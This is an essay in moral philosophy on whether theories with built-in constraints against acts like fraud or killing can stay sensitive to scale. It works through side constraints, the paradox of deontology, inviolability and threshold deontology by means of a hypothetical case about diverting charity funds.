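# Moral theories with built-in constraints, and whether they stay sensitive to scale and consequentialist

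## Constraints, consequences and scale: the terms and a test case

In moral philosophy, a constraint is a prohibition on some type of act, such as lying, stealing or killing, that holds even where breaking it would do more good than keeping it. Most people accept several constraints, but they also believe that it matters how well things turn out, and that it matters more when more lives are at stake. Consequentialism is the family of moral theories that start from this second belief, and its best-known member, utilitarianism, seems to leave no room for constraints. Philosophers have tried to reconcile the two beliefs in several ways. Some treat constraints as fixed limits on action, or as limits that no longer apply when enough is at stake. Others derive them from a special way of ranking outcomes, from the benefits of a shared code or a settled habit, or from what agents owe one another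 as cooperators.

### Ranking outcomes

Act-consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. This definition doesn't specify how to rank outcomes, and different rankings produce very different theories. The archetype, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, is Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total pleasure minus total pain. On that theory, a nurse with one painkiller and two patients must give it to the patient whose pain it would relieve more. Ethical egoism, which ranks outcomes by how good they are for the agent, is also act-consequentialist.

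Agents rarely know what their acts will lead to, so consequentialists usually add a rule for risk. Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, illustrates it with a choice of roads. An agent who goes West has a 1 in 4 chance of saving 100 lives and a 3 in 4 chance of saving 20. An agent who goes East saves 30 for certain. The expected number of lives saved is 100 × 1/4 + 20 × 3/4 = 40 for West and 30 for East, so the agent ought to go West, despite the 3 in 4 chance of saving ten fewer people.

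In this literature, "outcome" covers everything that would be the case if the agent performed the act, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* explicitly includes the action itself. If Abe breaks a promise, the outcome contains the broken promise as well as whatever follows from it. W. D. Ross objected to utilitarians that, on their view, a person ought to break a promise whenever doing so would create slightly more happiness than keeping it. An act-consequentialist who thinks broken promises are bad in themselves can agree with Ross, because they can rank the outcome with the broken promise lower.

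### Common aims and separate aims

That reply works for Ross's example, but it does not yet yield a constraint. The distinction between what Parfit called agent-neutral and agent-relative theories explains why. An agent-neutral theory gives everyone the same aims, while an agent-relative theory gives different agents different aims. If deception makes outcomes worse, we all share the aim that there be less of it, no matter who does the deceiving. Many people hold instead that each person should aim not to deceive others. That view is agent-relative, because each person's aim concerns their own conduct.

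The same contrast applies to single reasons, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* shows. If I have reason to telephone a friend because the call would make someone happy, the reason is agent-neutral, and calling an equally grateful stranger would do as well. If the reason is that the call would make my friend happy, it is agent-relative. The entry cautions that talk of "aims" is controversial here, since on some theories a moral principle limits how people may pursue their ends without giving them a further end.

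The two kinds of theory give different verdicts when one bad act would prevent several others. Samuel Scheffler (1985) used such cases to define an "agent-centred restriction", which is, roughly, a restriction that it is at least sometimes impermissible to violate even when doing so would minimise total violations of that same restriction and have no other morally relevant consequences. From here on, "constraint" has this strict sense and means a prohibition on a type of act that holds even in a minimising case, where one such act would prevent two or more comparable acts.

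Suppose that if Abe breaks his promise, Bert and Carl will keep theirs, and if he keeps it, both will break theirs. Other things being equal, one broken promise is better than two, so an agent-neutral ranking favours Abe's breaking his, however bad promise-breaking may be. According to common sense, he should keep it. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* (2011), McNaughton and Rawling describe a similar case in which I can stop you from killing two innocent people only by killing one myself. People who accept an absolute constraint against killing the innocent think I must not do this, though they agree that it would be wrong for you to kill the two. Scheffler saw an "air of paradox" in such views because they forbid the act that would result in the fewest forbidden acts.

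### What makes an act right, and how to choose one

People who never lie may not believe in a constraint against lying. They may only think that they would choose badly if they worked out the benefits of each lie. Philosophers therefore distinguish a criterion of rightness, which states what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for deciding what to do. In *Act-utilitarianism*, R. Eugene Bales (1971) argued that critics who pointed to the practical difficulties of applying the theory had failed to distinguish the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* draws a parallel with investment. An investment is good because of its total return, but the best way to choose one may be to buy an index fund without making any forecasts.

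The classical utilitarians already thought this way. Bentham did not expect anyone to run his calculus before every moral judgement, and Henry Sidgwick held that the end that supplies the criterion need not be the one people consciously aim at. The index fund example shows that a theory can tell people to ignore it when they decide without refuting itself, contrary to what some opponents claim. Their fallback objection, that such a theory loses its force, is better, but people can still use the criterion to compare decision procedures and revise them as they learn more.

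Parfit gives a reason why the gap between criterion and procedure might be wide. People easily deceive themselves about the effects of what they want to do. Someone who wishes another person dead will find it easy to believe that the death would be for the best. Outcomes will therefore be better if people are strongly disposed not to kill unless they believe that killing would make the outcome very much better. Parfit thought that similar though weaker claims hold for deception and coercion. An act-consequentialist can thus have, on consequentialist grounds, much the same reluctance to deceive as someone who thinks deception wrong in itself. They still disagree about why deception is wrong when it is, and about whether someone acts rightly in telling a lie that they correctly judge would do slightly more good.

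### Sensitivity to scale

The vocabulary for sensitivity to scale is more recent. In *Scope-sensitive ethics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Richard Ngo (2021) tried to isolate what he finds compelling in utilitarianism without accepting the rest. He tentatively defines a scope-sensitive ethics as one that endorses actions that, in expectation, produce more of what intuitively makes individual lives good, such as happiness or satisfied preferences, or less of what makes them bad, such as suffering or betrayal. It also tends to endorse actions "much more strongly" when they increase the good things or reduce the bad ones much more.

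Ngo included the word "tendency" because he wanted a view that does not require people to maximise welfare in every case and that lets them abide by other constraints. He also treats scope-sensitivity as a matter of degree, and he distinguishes sensitivity in principle, which holds across a wide range of cases including far-fetched ones, from sensitivity in practice, which holds in realistic circumstances. A deontologist (someone who thinks that duties do not all derive from good outcomes) might follow the rule "try to save the world, if it's in danger" alongside a rule against lying. If the two rules seldom conflict, Ngo thinks, that person may be nearly as scope-sensitive in practice as a classical utilitarian. His contrasting example is average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average welfare. It counts a world with twice as many equally happy people as no better, so it is not scope-sensitive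 in principle, though it may be in practice.

Ngo concedes that the idea may be too weak, because people could call themselves scope-sensitive and then add enough constraints that they never have to act on it. He hopes the practical version rules this out. It does so only if one considers how often a given constraint interferes when the stakes are high, and that frequency will vary from theory to theory.

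In the comments under *Scope-sensitive ethics*, Lukas Finnveden made a more technical objection to the words "in expectation". In their usual technical sense, they imply valuing happiness and the other goods roughly in proportion to their amount. The second half of the definition would then seem superfluous. The view would also be open to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises so vast a benefit that even a minute chance of his delivering it outweighs everything else. Another commenter, Ben West, replied that the thing one values linearly could be some complicated function of happiness and the other goods. As a toy example, let x be the amount of good and S an S-shaped function that rises with x but never passes a ceiling, and let the agent maximise the expected value E[S(x)]. More good still scores higher than less, but because S is capped, a minute chance of a vast benefit adds little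 to the expected value. Finnveden accepted this and recommended that Ngo reword the definition if that was what he meant.

West's function does protect against the mugger, but it fits the second half of Ngo's definition less well. A simpler curve with a ceiling of 1, S(x) = x/(x + 1000), shows why. Saving 11 people instead of 10 adds about 0.00098 to the score, while saving two million instead of one million adds about 0.0005, roughly half as much. An agent with this function always prefers to save more people, but it cares less about the second million people than about the eleventh person. A curve that flattens later has the same problem at larger numbers, because the gains under any ceiling must eventually shrink.

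### The two charities

Suppose Ana directs a charity. Another charity holds money that will save 10 people if she leaves it alone. She can file a false report to have the money transferred to her own charity, where it will save n people. Nobody will ever find out, which removes the easy objections to the fraud, such as punishment or donors' loss of trust, so the deception and the taking can be judged in themselves.

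One form of act-consequentialism ranks outcomes only by the number of lives saved. At n = 11, taking the money saves one more person than leaving it, so Ana ought to file the false report and would act wrongly if she did not. The verdict is the same at n = 50, where the margin is 40 lives, and at n = 1,000,000, where it is 999,990. The outcomes tie at n = 10, and below that she ought to leave the money alone. This theory gives no weight at any n to the lie or to the other charity's claim to its funds.

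Many people find the verdict at n = 11 wrong. It seems to them that one extra life does not entitle Ana to defraud people who are doing nearly as much good as she would. The best-known case of this kind is Transplant, in which a doctor could secretly kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that most people find the killing abominable, though it cites no survey. Ana's fraud is a lesser wrong than the doctor's killing, so the same judgement does not automatically apply to her. Ross's promise is a closer match because it also involves a small gain and a breach of faith. Some utilitarians answer that such cases are too abnormal for ordinary intuitions to be reliable. They have a point about Ana, because no real director could be sure that her figure was 11 and not 9, or that the fraud would stay secret, and some of the unease may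 come from those doubts. The example rules them out by stipulation, but they may still affect a reader's intuitions.

At n = 1,000,000, refusing becomes the harder choice to accept, because 999,990 more people would die so that Ana could avoid making one false report. In a footnote to *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, Stephen Emet remarks, without arguing for it, that an absolute restriction on killing the innocent "seems implausible" if it would hold even when a killing was the only way to prevent the annihilation of all sentient life. Anyone who agrees with him about killing will find it hard to defend an unlimited ban on false reports. The middle figure, n = 50, is included because it is a hard case. The false report would save 50 people instead of the 10 the other charity would save, and it is far from obvious whether that is enough to justify it.

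An act-consequentialist can deal with the two extremes by counting the deception as part of the outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that Ana's fraud is as bad as the loss of five lives. Then taking the money is worse than leaving it at n = 11, where she gains only one life, and better at n = 50 and n = 1,000,000. These verdicts together look like a constraint with a sensible limit.

A variant of the case shows that such a penalty is not a constraint. This time no lives depend on what Ana does. Unless she deceives one of her donors, two other directors will each deceive one of theirs, and the three deceptions are equally serious. If only lives count, the outcomes tie and either choice is right. If each deception counts as five lives lost, the total is 5 if Ana deceives her donor and 10 if she refuses, so she ought to deceive. A heavier penalty only widens the gap in favour of deceiving. Transplant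 has a variant with the same structure, in which the five patients are dying because someone tried to murder them. Treating killings as worse than other deaths no longer protects the healthy patient, since killing him would mean fewer killings overall. According to the encyclopedia, most people still think that the doctor must not kill him, because her duty concerns the killing she herself does.

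Any theory that claims to do better with Ana's case faces three questions. The first is whether it gives her a verdict without a fresh calculation. An absolute ban on false reports does, because she can apply it without knowing n. The second is whether it responds to how much is at stake, so that the verdict, or at least the strength of the reasons behind it, differs between n = 11 and n = 1,000,000. A theory will struggle to do both, since if n matters, somebody apparently has to estimate it. The third is whether the theory still explains rightness by outcomes, so that Ana's fraud, when it is wrong, is wrong because of how the outcomes rank and not for some other reason. Calling a theory "consequentialist" doesn't answer this question, because philosophers dispute which theories deserve the name, and some reserve it for agent-neutral ones.

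## Side constraints: prohibitions that no end outweighs

Robert Nozick gave the best-known account of constraints as fixed limits on action in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a book mainly about the state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, he held that a legitimate state may do no more than protect people's rights to life, liberty, property and contract. He based this conclusion on a view of rights as "side constraints", which means that a person may pursue any end she likes, but only by acts that violate nobody's rights. Such rights rule out certain acts whatever their purpose, and don't give her an end to pursue.

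### Rights as limits and rights as goals

Someone could instead care about rights by trying to minimize violations of them. Nozick called this view a "utilitarianism of rights". Like utilitarianism, it has a single total to improve, but that total is the amount of rights violation in a society, weighted by seriousness, so a murder adds more than a theft.

An example in lecture notes from Pomona College shows how little this change helps. A town sheriff can prevent a riot that would kill ten innocent people by executing one innocent man. Utilitarians seem committed to the execution, although according to the notes it could have many other consequences that outweigh the ten lives. A utilitarian of rights seems committed to it as well, because the rioters would violate ten people's right to life and the sheriff would violate only one person's. Anyone who objects that the execution violates the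 man's rights therefore can't mean that such violations should be kept to a minimum. If his right is a side constraint, the sheriff may call for reinforcements or help the ten escape, but he may not execute him.

The two views also differ on the minimising variant of Ana's case, where two other directors will each deceive a donor unless she deceives one of hers. Suppose each deception cheats the donor out of money and so violates a property right. There is one violation if Ana deceives her donor and two if she refuses, so the utilitarianism of rights requires her to deceive. A side constraint forbids it, and would still forbid it if her refusal led a hundred directors to cheat their donors.

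The utilitarianism of rights and side constraints agree in the original two-charities case. Suppose the people whom the charities save are dying of a disease. For Nozick, the right to life is a right not to be killed, so nobody violates it by failing to pay for treatment. There is then one violation if Ana takes the money and none if she leaves it, so the utilitarianism of rights forbids the fraud whether n is 11 or 1,000,000. If the money instead pays for guards who protect people from murderers, the theory requires the fraud once the extra murders prevented outweigh it. So a theory that treats rights as a goal does respond to scale, but only to the scale of rights violations.

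Nozick preferred limits to goals because persons are separate. Someone who puts up with the dentist's drill to avoid worse pain later makes a sacrifice for her own benefit. When one person is made to sacrifice something so that others benefit, no larger being both makes the sacrifice and benefits from it. Nozick connected this with Kant's principle that people are ends and not merely means. According to the Essential Scholars guide to his thought (2022), he believed the constraints protect each person's capacity to shape her life according to an overall plan and so give it meaning. On the guide's reading, recognising this capacity in other people means seeing that nobody may use them as a means to others' ends.

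This argument leaves two gaps. First, the donors whom the other directors will cheat have life plans too, and so do the ten people in the path of the riot. If the capacity to live by a plan matters so much, it is not obvious why it should only limit what people do and not also give them the goal of protecting as many such lives as possible. The second gap is in how strong a constraint the argument supports. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) argues that *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* makes "an illicit slide" here between "to some extent" and "entirely". The separateness of persons does seem to give some reason against making one person bear a loss for another's gain, but Nozick would need a further argument to show that no gain, however large, could justify it.

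### The paradox of deontology

Nozick noticed the first gap himself and asked whether it might be irrational to accept a side constraint rather than a view on which people should minimise violations of it. Scheffler's phrase "air of paradox" refers to the same difficulty, which philosophers now usually call the paradox of deontology. It can be stated as an argument with four premises.

1. Violations of the constraint are morally objectionable, so it is undesirable that they happen.
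2. If it is undesirable that they happen, then, other things being equal, it is more undesirable that more of them happen.
3. In a minimising case, one violation by the agent would prevent two or more comparable violations, and nothing else of moral relevance differs.
4. If one of two options is certain to achieve a desirable goal better than the other, then, other things being equal, it cannot be wrong to choose it.
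5. Therefore, in a minimising case, it is not wrong for the agent to commit the violation.

A constraint, by definition, contradicts the conclusion. Scheffler thought that something like the fourth premise lies very deep in our idea of rational choice, and that a defender of constraints should explain why it does not apply here, but he did not claim to have refuted constraints in this way. Portmore (2021) reports in *Consequentializing Constraints* that several philosophers have drawn the opposite lesson and treat the constraints in commonsense morality as a decisive objection to act-consequentialism. Portmore disagrees because he thinks an agent-relative form of act-consequentialism accommodates constraints better than side constraints do.

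The quickest way to resist the argument is to deny that constraints have anything to do with goals, but this fits killing and fraud poorly. A chess player who keeps to the rules is not trying to minimise illegal moves in the tournament, and nobody finds her irrational. By contrast, almost everyone who accepts a constraint against killing also thinks people ought to prevent killings when they can do so by innocent means. They already have the goal of fewer killings, so they need to explain why the constraint should take precedence over it.

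### The agent's relation to her own acts

One explanation is that people are responsible for their own actions in a way that they are not responsible for other people's. The survey article *Deontology* expresses this idea in terms of aims, which an agent-relative theory makes different for different people. If Ana refuses to deceive her donor, the other directors fail in their aims, but she does not fail in hers. On this view the fourth premise fails because other things are not equal. Ana deceives someone in only one of the two options, and that difference matters to what she in particular should do.

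There is some evidence that ordinary people think along these lines. *Moral Judgment and Deontology* (May, 2014), a review of experiments, describes a study in which participants compared an agent who poisons one person to save five with an agent who saves five by withholding an antidote from one. They consistently judged the active harm worse, though in experiments of this type the difference is sometimes small. May suggests that this and several other findings may reflect a single principle, that it is worse for an agent to be more involved in bringing about a bad outcome.

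Distinct aims restate the constraint without justifying it. Scheffler could grant that a constraint gives Ana an aim of her own and still ask why she should have that aim. If the answer is that she has a special interest in her own conduct, her refusal begins to look self-indulgent, since two donors lose their money so that her record stays clean. It makes no difference to a donor which director cheats him. A defender can reply that Ana may refuse because of what she would be doing to her donor, without thinking about her record. That is a more attractive account of her motive, but it shifts the explanation from Ana to her donor, and the other two donors have as good a claim on her concern as he has.

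There is also a problem of size. A special responsibility for one's own acts would presumably make them count for more, and what counts for more can still be outweighed. Suppose Ana's own deception counts three times as much for her as anyone else's. She should then refuse when two other directors would cheat their donors, since 3 is more than 2, and go ahead when four would. To turn this into a side constraint the multiplier would have to be infinite, and nothing in the idea of responsibility for one's own acts suggests that it is. (Nor is it clear what Ana should do if one deception now would prevent several of her own later.)

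### The victim's status

Frances Kamm, a leading non-consequentialist, explains these prohibitions by appeal to the person who would be the victim. Voorhoeve, who interviewed her in 2003, reports that she bases her conclusions about harming and saving people on a view of their moral status. Part of that status is inviolability, which depends on what morality permits others to do to a person, not on what actually happens to her. In a 1992 article, Kamm argued that a morality that let people commit violations to minimise the total number would make everyone less inviolable, including the people it saved, even if nobody acted on the permission.

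Suppose five people will be murdered unless someone kills a sixth. If killing the sixth is wrong, all six people are morally protected from being killed to prevent other murders. The five will die, but their murderers act wrongly, and the murders do not change what is permissible. None of the six has this protection if killing the sixth is permissible, and none would have had it even if there had been no murderers.

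Kamm's account has an advantage over Nozick's here. If constraints protected something people could have more or less of, such as the capacity to carry out a life plan, one could always ask why a single violation should not be used to secure more of it. Killing the sixth person to save the five does not make anyone more inviolable in Kamm's sense, because the status of all six depends on whether the killing is permissible, not on how many survive. The fourth premise therefore does not apply to inviolability.

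The obvious objection is that the five have the same status as the sixth. Their murderers are about to treat them in the way this status forbids, and a rescuer who refuses to kill leaves all five to die. Respect for inviolable beings might well include defending them. Kamm can answer that the five are violated but not violable, since nobody had permission to kill them. The distinction is sound, but it does not help the five. Suppose the six do not yet know which of them could be killed to save the others. If morality forbids the killing and everyone except the murderers complies, each has a 5 in 6 chance of dying. If morality permits the killing and the rescuer goes ahead, the chance is 1 in 6, so all six would be safer with the lower status. Kamm's defender may reply that status concerns what sort of being one is, not how long one is likely to live. That is fair, but the defender must still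 explain why the six should care more about their status than about their lives.

It is also doubtful that permission to sacrifice the one lowers a person's status overall. It makes each person easier to sacrifice, but it also gives each a stronger claim to rescue, which is a kind of importance too, because others may now save her even by sacrificing someone else. In *The Coptown Case*, Binder (2015) denies that inviolability gives people any more dignity than having their welfare counted in the utilitarian calculation. He also uses hypothetical problems about deserved punishment under uncertainty to argue that deontologists cannot avoid trade-offs between people.

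Finally, even if it would be good for human beings to be inviolable, it does not follow that they are. Kamm needs an independent reason to believe that they have this status. If her reason is that killing the sixth person seems wrong, she has assumed the judgement that the status was meant to justify. People who accept constraints can still learn a good deal from her argument about what they are committed to, but someone who shares Scheffler's puzzlement has little reason to be persuaded by it.

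### What ordinary people think

Both explanations start from the judgement that it is wrong to commit one violation to prevent several. Philosophers generally assume that common sense agrees. Lopez, Zamzow, Gill and Nichols tested this in *Side Constraints and the Structure of Commonsense Ethics* (2009). As May describes the experiments, people without philosophical training read stories in which the main character could break a commitment of his own, such as a promise, to help another person keep a larger number of such commitments. Participants tended to think that he should not. In other stories, he had made all the commitments himself and could keep most of them only by breaking one. Here participants tended to think that he should break it. So they were willing to count commitments, but mainly when the character would break one of his own whatever he did.

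A believer in constraints would predict the first result, but it is modest evidence. May notes that some of the differences were small, especially in the second experiment. Each participant also saw both kinds of story and could have guessed what contrast the researchers expected. May concludes only that people might accept a principle that, all else being equal, one has more reason to keep one's own commitments than to help others keep theirs. That principle is much weaker than a side constraint, which no reason outweighs.

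Promises are also a slightly awkward test. *Deontology* distinguishes constraints, such as the one against torture, from duties of special relationship. Constraints protect everybody, while a person owes special duties only to those she is connected to, for instance by a promise. A participant who thinks the character should keep his word may be thinking of what he owes to the person who relied on it. The participant might judge differently if he had to deceive one stranger to stop two others from being deceived, which is closer to Ana's situation.

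No one appears to have directly replicated the study. Nichols and several collaborators instead studied how people acquire such rules. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that participants in earlier experiments inferred that a rule was "act-based" after seeing only one violation, in which an agent intentionally caused an outcome. An act-based rule prohibits intentionally producing the outcome but not allowing it. They suggest that people expect new rules to have this form because most of the rules they have already learnt do.

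In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues trace the inference to a statistical idea called the size principle, which May (2023) explains with dice in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*. A friend picks a die at random from dice with between six and ten sides, rolls it twelve times, and gets a number below 6 every time. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but they are (10/6)¹², or about 460, times as probable with the six-sided die as with the ten-sided one. Now suppose that a child hears adults object only when people break their own promises, and never when they fail to prevent others from breaking theirs. This evidence fits both a narrow rule against breaking one's own promises and a wide rule to minimise broken promises. If, for illustration, half of the violations of the wide rule are failures to prevent, each objection to someone's own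 broken promise doubles the odds in favour of the narrow rule, and ten objections raise them by a factor of 1,024.

If this is right, people who balk at minimising violations have drawn a reasonable conclusion about the rule their elders were teaching, and are not just reacting emotionally. But May points out that what parents or society treat as a violation isn't necessarily a good guide to ethics. Nichols defends act-based rules on the grounds that they are easier to follow and enforce, and so serve human aims better. A consequentialist could accept that defence, but it would not satisfy Nozick or Kamm, who thought that constraints hold whether or not they are useful.

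The evidence suggests that ordinary people's constraints are not absolute. May concludes from an experiment by Nichols and Mallon that few people will think it wrong to sacrifice one person to save a billion, especially if that person would die anyway. *Sidetracked by trolleys*, a critique of research on sacrificial dilemmas, disputes researchers' frequent assumption that participants who approve of a sacrifice in one case reject the rule against harming people. Very few participants approve of the sacrifice in every case, and most change their minds from one case to the next. This would make no sense if they had simply rejected the rule, but it makes good sense if they accept it and think that other considerations can sometimes outweigh it.

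### Ana's verdict at every n

Under an absolute side constraint against fraud, Ana can decide what to do without estimating n. She still has to recognise that filing a false report is fraud, and less clear cases, such as a report that is accurate but misleading, may take judgement. As long as her constraints only prohibit actions, she always has a permitted option, which is to leave the money alone.

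A believer in side constraints can agree that 999,990 additional deaths are incomparably worse than one false report and still hold that Ana may not file it, since that verdict does not rest on outcomes. *Deontology* distinguishes deontological theories from rule-consequentialism by where agent-relative considerations get their force. In rule-consequentialism, a rule against fraud gives each person an aim of her own, but the justification for the rule is the good it does for everyone. In a deontological theory, some such considerations matter in their own right. If Ana's fraud is wrong on Nozick's view, it is wrong because the money belongs to someone else.

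The verdict is also the same at n = 11 as at n = 1,000,000. Within the limits, a believer in side constraints can still care about scale as much as any utilitarian does, and at n = 1,000,000 she would have every reason to plead with the other charity to hand over its money. If permitted means are usually available, she may be scope-sensitive in practice, in Ngo's sense. The two-charities case is built so that they are not, and there the extra lives have no effect on what she may do. Nolan (2009), in *Consequentialism and Side Constraints*, argues that absolute side constraints are seriously counterintuitive in high-stakes cases like this one. He examines five ways their defenders might respond and finds them all inadequate. Nozick wrote in a footnote that he hoped largely to avoid the question of whether side constraints are absolute or whether people may violate them to avert "catastrophic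 moral horror".

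## Thresholds and risk: making constraints respond to scale

Michael Moore, a legal philosopher, answered the question that Nozick put aside. In a 1989 article on torture, he called himself a "threshold deontologist". *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander, 2000) explains that, on this view, some acts are wrong even though they do more good than harm, but if they do enough good, and especially if they avert something horrible, the agent may do them and perhaps must. For example, nobody may torture one innocent person to save two or three others from torture. At some larger number of victims, the prohibition no longer applies, and whether torture is permissible depends on the consequences.

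This is probably what most people who accept constraints believe. It lets Ana refuse to defraud the other charity to save one extra life without committing her to refuse when the fraud would save 999,990. But it is hard to say where the prohibition gives way and why it does so there.

### Three kinds of threshold

In *Law, Economics, and Morality*, the legal scholars Zamir and Medina (2010) try to state the threshold exactly. They start from cost-benefit analysis, the economists' method of adding up the gains and losses from an act or a legal rule. *Deontological Morality and Economic Analysis of Law* (Medina and Zamir 2019) points out that the welfare economics behind this method attaches no intrinsic value to prohibitions on lying, promise-breaking or actively harming people. Zamir and Medina keep the method but constrain it. An act or rule that infringes a constraint is permissible only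 if its benefits pass a test, which they express as a mathematical threshold function. They apply such functions to contract law, freedom of speech and the fight against terrorism, among other fields.

Simple functions with invented numbers are enough for Ana's case. Let v be the number of people the other charity will save if she leaves its money alone, so that v = 10 in the original example. One possible test is a fixed surplus. Ana may take the money only if she saves at least 100 more people than the other charity would, or n − v ≥ 100, which permits the fraud from n = 110. Another is a ratio of 5 to 1, or n ≥ 5v, which permits it from n = 50. A combined test demands the surplus on top of the ratio, n ≥ 5v + 100, and permits it from n = 150. (It would be weaker to ask Ana to pass the first two tests separately, because at n = 110 she passes both.)

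All three forbid the fraud at n = 11 and permit it at n = 1,000,000, but their verdicts differ at n = 50 and when v changes. The table gives the smallest n at which Ana may take the money.

| People the other charity would save (v) | Fixed surplus of 100 | Ratio of 5 to 1 | Combined test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 110 | 50 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5,000 | 5,100 |

If the other charity would waste its money, the ratio test lets Ana defraud it to save a single life. The ratio only adds weight to the losses of people the charity would have helped, so if there are none, it offers no protection against fraud. The fixed surplus test lets Ana deprive 1,000 people of rescue by the other charity to save a tenth more people elsewhere. The combined test avoids both problems but requires defending two numbers instead of one.

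A threshold applies only to the agent's own breach, unlike the penalty of five lives in the first section, which failed to produce a constraint because it applied to every deception, whoever committed it. When Ana can deceive one of her donors to stop two other directors from deceiving theirs, the two deceptions count only as harms she could prevent. They fall far short of anything comparable to 100 lives, so she must refuse. If her refusal would lead many thousands of directors to cheat their donors, she may deceive hers.

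### Whether the number is arbitrary

In *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, Ellis imagines terrorists who will kill a hostage unless I murder somebody else. In the next case they hold two hostages, and so on up to an airliner with 400 people on board. Most deontologists who are not absolutists think I must refuse in the first case and may commit the murder in the last. According to Ellis, these deontologists seem committed to four claims that cannot all be true.

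1. There is some number of hostages at which the murder stops being wrong.
2. Nobody can specify that number in a non-arbitrary way.
3. The number marks the difference between right and wrong.
4. The difference between right and wrong cannot be arbitrary.

The traditional reply is that finding the threshold takes judgement. Ross took a similar view of conflicts between duties, which he thought people must weigh by discernment, without any higher rule. Ellis dismisses the reply as "little more than bluff and rhetoric", because judgement needs considerations to weigh. The fact that ten deaths are worse than two is obviously relevant, but it doesn't show that the cutoff is ten.

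Ellis also finds it implausible that there is a correct number which we happen not to know. He can make sense of the belief that God turns a fetus into a person at a precise moment nobody can detect, though he thinks it false, because there could be facts about persons that escape us. But in the hostage cases we already know how many people will die and how, and it is hard to imagine a further fact that would explain why the cutoff falls at 27 and not at 26.

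Ellis traces the trouble to what a threshold compares. For a deontologist, the wrongness of murder does not depend on its consequences, but the case for committing it depends entirely on them. He contrasts this with speed limits, where the rule and the excuse for breaking it both serve to protect life and limb. A driver who speeds along an empty road to get a heart attack patient to hospital has a good excuse, and people who disagree about less urgent trips still know how to argue about them. Ellis sees no such common purpose in the case of murder. Hurd (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, reports a similar complaint from Alexander, who regards thresholds as ad hoc additions that rescue deontology from counterexamples but are unconnected to the rest of the theory.

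Vagueness is a fair reply to the part of this objection that concerns precision. Some men are bald, even though there is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald. Ellis himself believes that a fetus does not become a person at any precise moment, although a great deal depends morally on whether it has become one. A threshold deontologist can likewise hold that n = 11 is clearly too few and n = 1,000,000 clearly enough, with no definite answer for some range in between. The numbers 110, 50 and 150 are then like a legal age of majority, an exact cutoff set within an indefinite range because somebody has to decide.

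Vagueness does not explain why the blurred region lies around 100 rather than 10,000. A defender can give a partial answer by comparing thresholds. The threshold for a false report should be lower than the threshold for killing, and the threshold for defrauding a hospital should be higher than the threshold for defrauding a yacht club. Such comparisons bear on where a threshold belongs, which is what Ellis asked for. But they only fix the thresholds relative to one another, so they would all still hold if every threshold were ten times higher.

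### One extra life

A sharp threshold also seems to give absurd importance to one additional person. Under the fixed surplus, Ana acts wrongly if she takes the money at n = 109 but permissibly at n = 110.

Any theory that sorts acts into right and wrong has this feature. If only the number of lives counts, leaving the money alone is right at n = 9 and wrong at n = 11. This is not puzzling, because the reasons on the two sides change gradually and the verdict changes when one side comes to outweigh the other. A threshold deontologist can describe Ana's choice in the same way. Her reason to take the money grows with each additional person, and her reason against the fraud is as strong as the reason to save 100 people. The balance is then (n − 10) − 100, which is −99 when n = 11, −1 when n = 109 and +1 when n = 111. At 109 the fraud is only just wrong, and Ana would deserve little blame for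 it.

This reply works only if reasons of both kinds count at every n. If consequences had no weight below the threshold and decided everything above it, a serious wrong at n = 109 would become innocent at n = 110. Some of Alexander's description of Moore suggests such a switch, with consequentialist principles overriding deontological ones at a certain number of lives. The weighing version is better, and it can also explain why Ana still has something to put right when the fraud is permissible. According to Lazar's *Duty and Doubt*, deontologists ordinarily hold that people can wrong others even when they act permissibly, and that they may then owe an apology or reparation. At n = 1,000,000 Ana may take the money, but she ought to repay it if she can.

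Weighing does presuppose that the two kinds of reason are comparable, which Ellis doubted. Lazar argues that they must be. Suppose the only way to save a national park from mining is to set off an explosion that will kill an innocent person, and that nobody can compare the beauty of the park with the wrong of killing. If the chance of killing anyone were minute instead, we would naturally conclude that the park matters more than the risk. But if we can compare the park with a small risk of killing, we can raise the risk step by step until the two are about equal, and then we have compared the park with the killing after all. So if the two are incomparable when the death is certain, they are incomparable at every probability. In that case we could hardly ever choose rationally, since almost any choice carries some tiny risk of killing someone.

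The argument is good, but it leaves one reply open. Perhaps the park clearly outweighs a one-in-a-billion risk, and the comparison gradually becomes indeterminate as the risk rises, without ever reaching a point of equality. That would avoid the paralysis and still leave the serious cases unresolved. But it would not help an opponent of thresholds much, since this gradual indeterminacy is close to the blurred region that the defender of vagueness already accepts.

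### The two skiers

So far Ana has known both n and that her report would be a fraud. But people are often unsure whether an act would break a constraint, which is a problem even for absolutists, who reject every threshold discussed so far. Forbidding any act with some chance of killing an innocent person would rule out nearly everything, including driving, while forbidding only acts that are certain to kill one would rule out almost nothing. The natural compromise is a threshold for how probable a breach may be, rather than for how much good would justify one.

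Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argued that this compromise fails. In their example, as Tarsney (2018) restates it in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, two people are skiing down a mountain on separate paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people unless you shoot him. Under your moral theory, you must kill a deliberate attacker to save his victims but must never kill someone who endangers them innocently, and you cannot be sure whether either skier knows he is endangering anyone.

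Suppose your theory lets you shoot a skier when the chance that he is innocent is below 5 per cent, and each of two skiers independently has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. Then you ought to shoot each of them. But the chance that both are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9216, so shooting both carries a 7.84 per cent chance of killing at least one innocent person, which your theory forbids. The theory therefore requires you to shoot each skier but forbids you to shoot both, although it seems obvious that if you ought to do one thing and ought to do another, you ought to do both.

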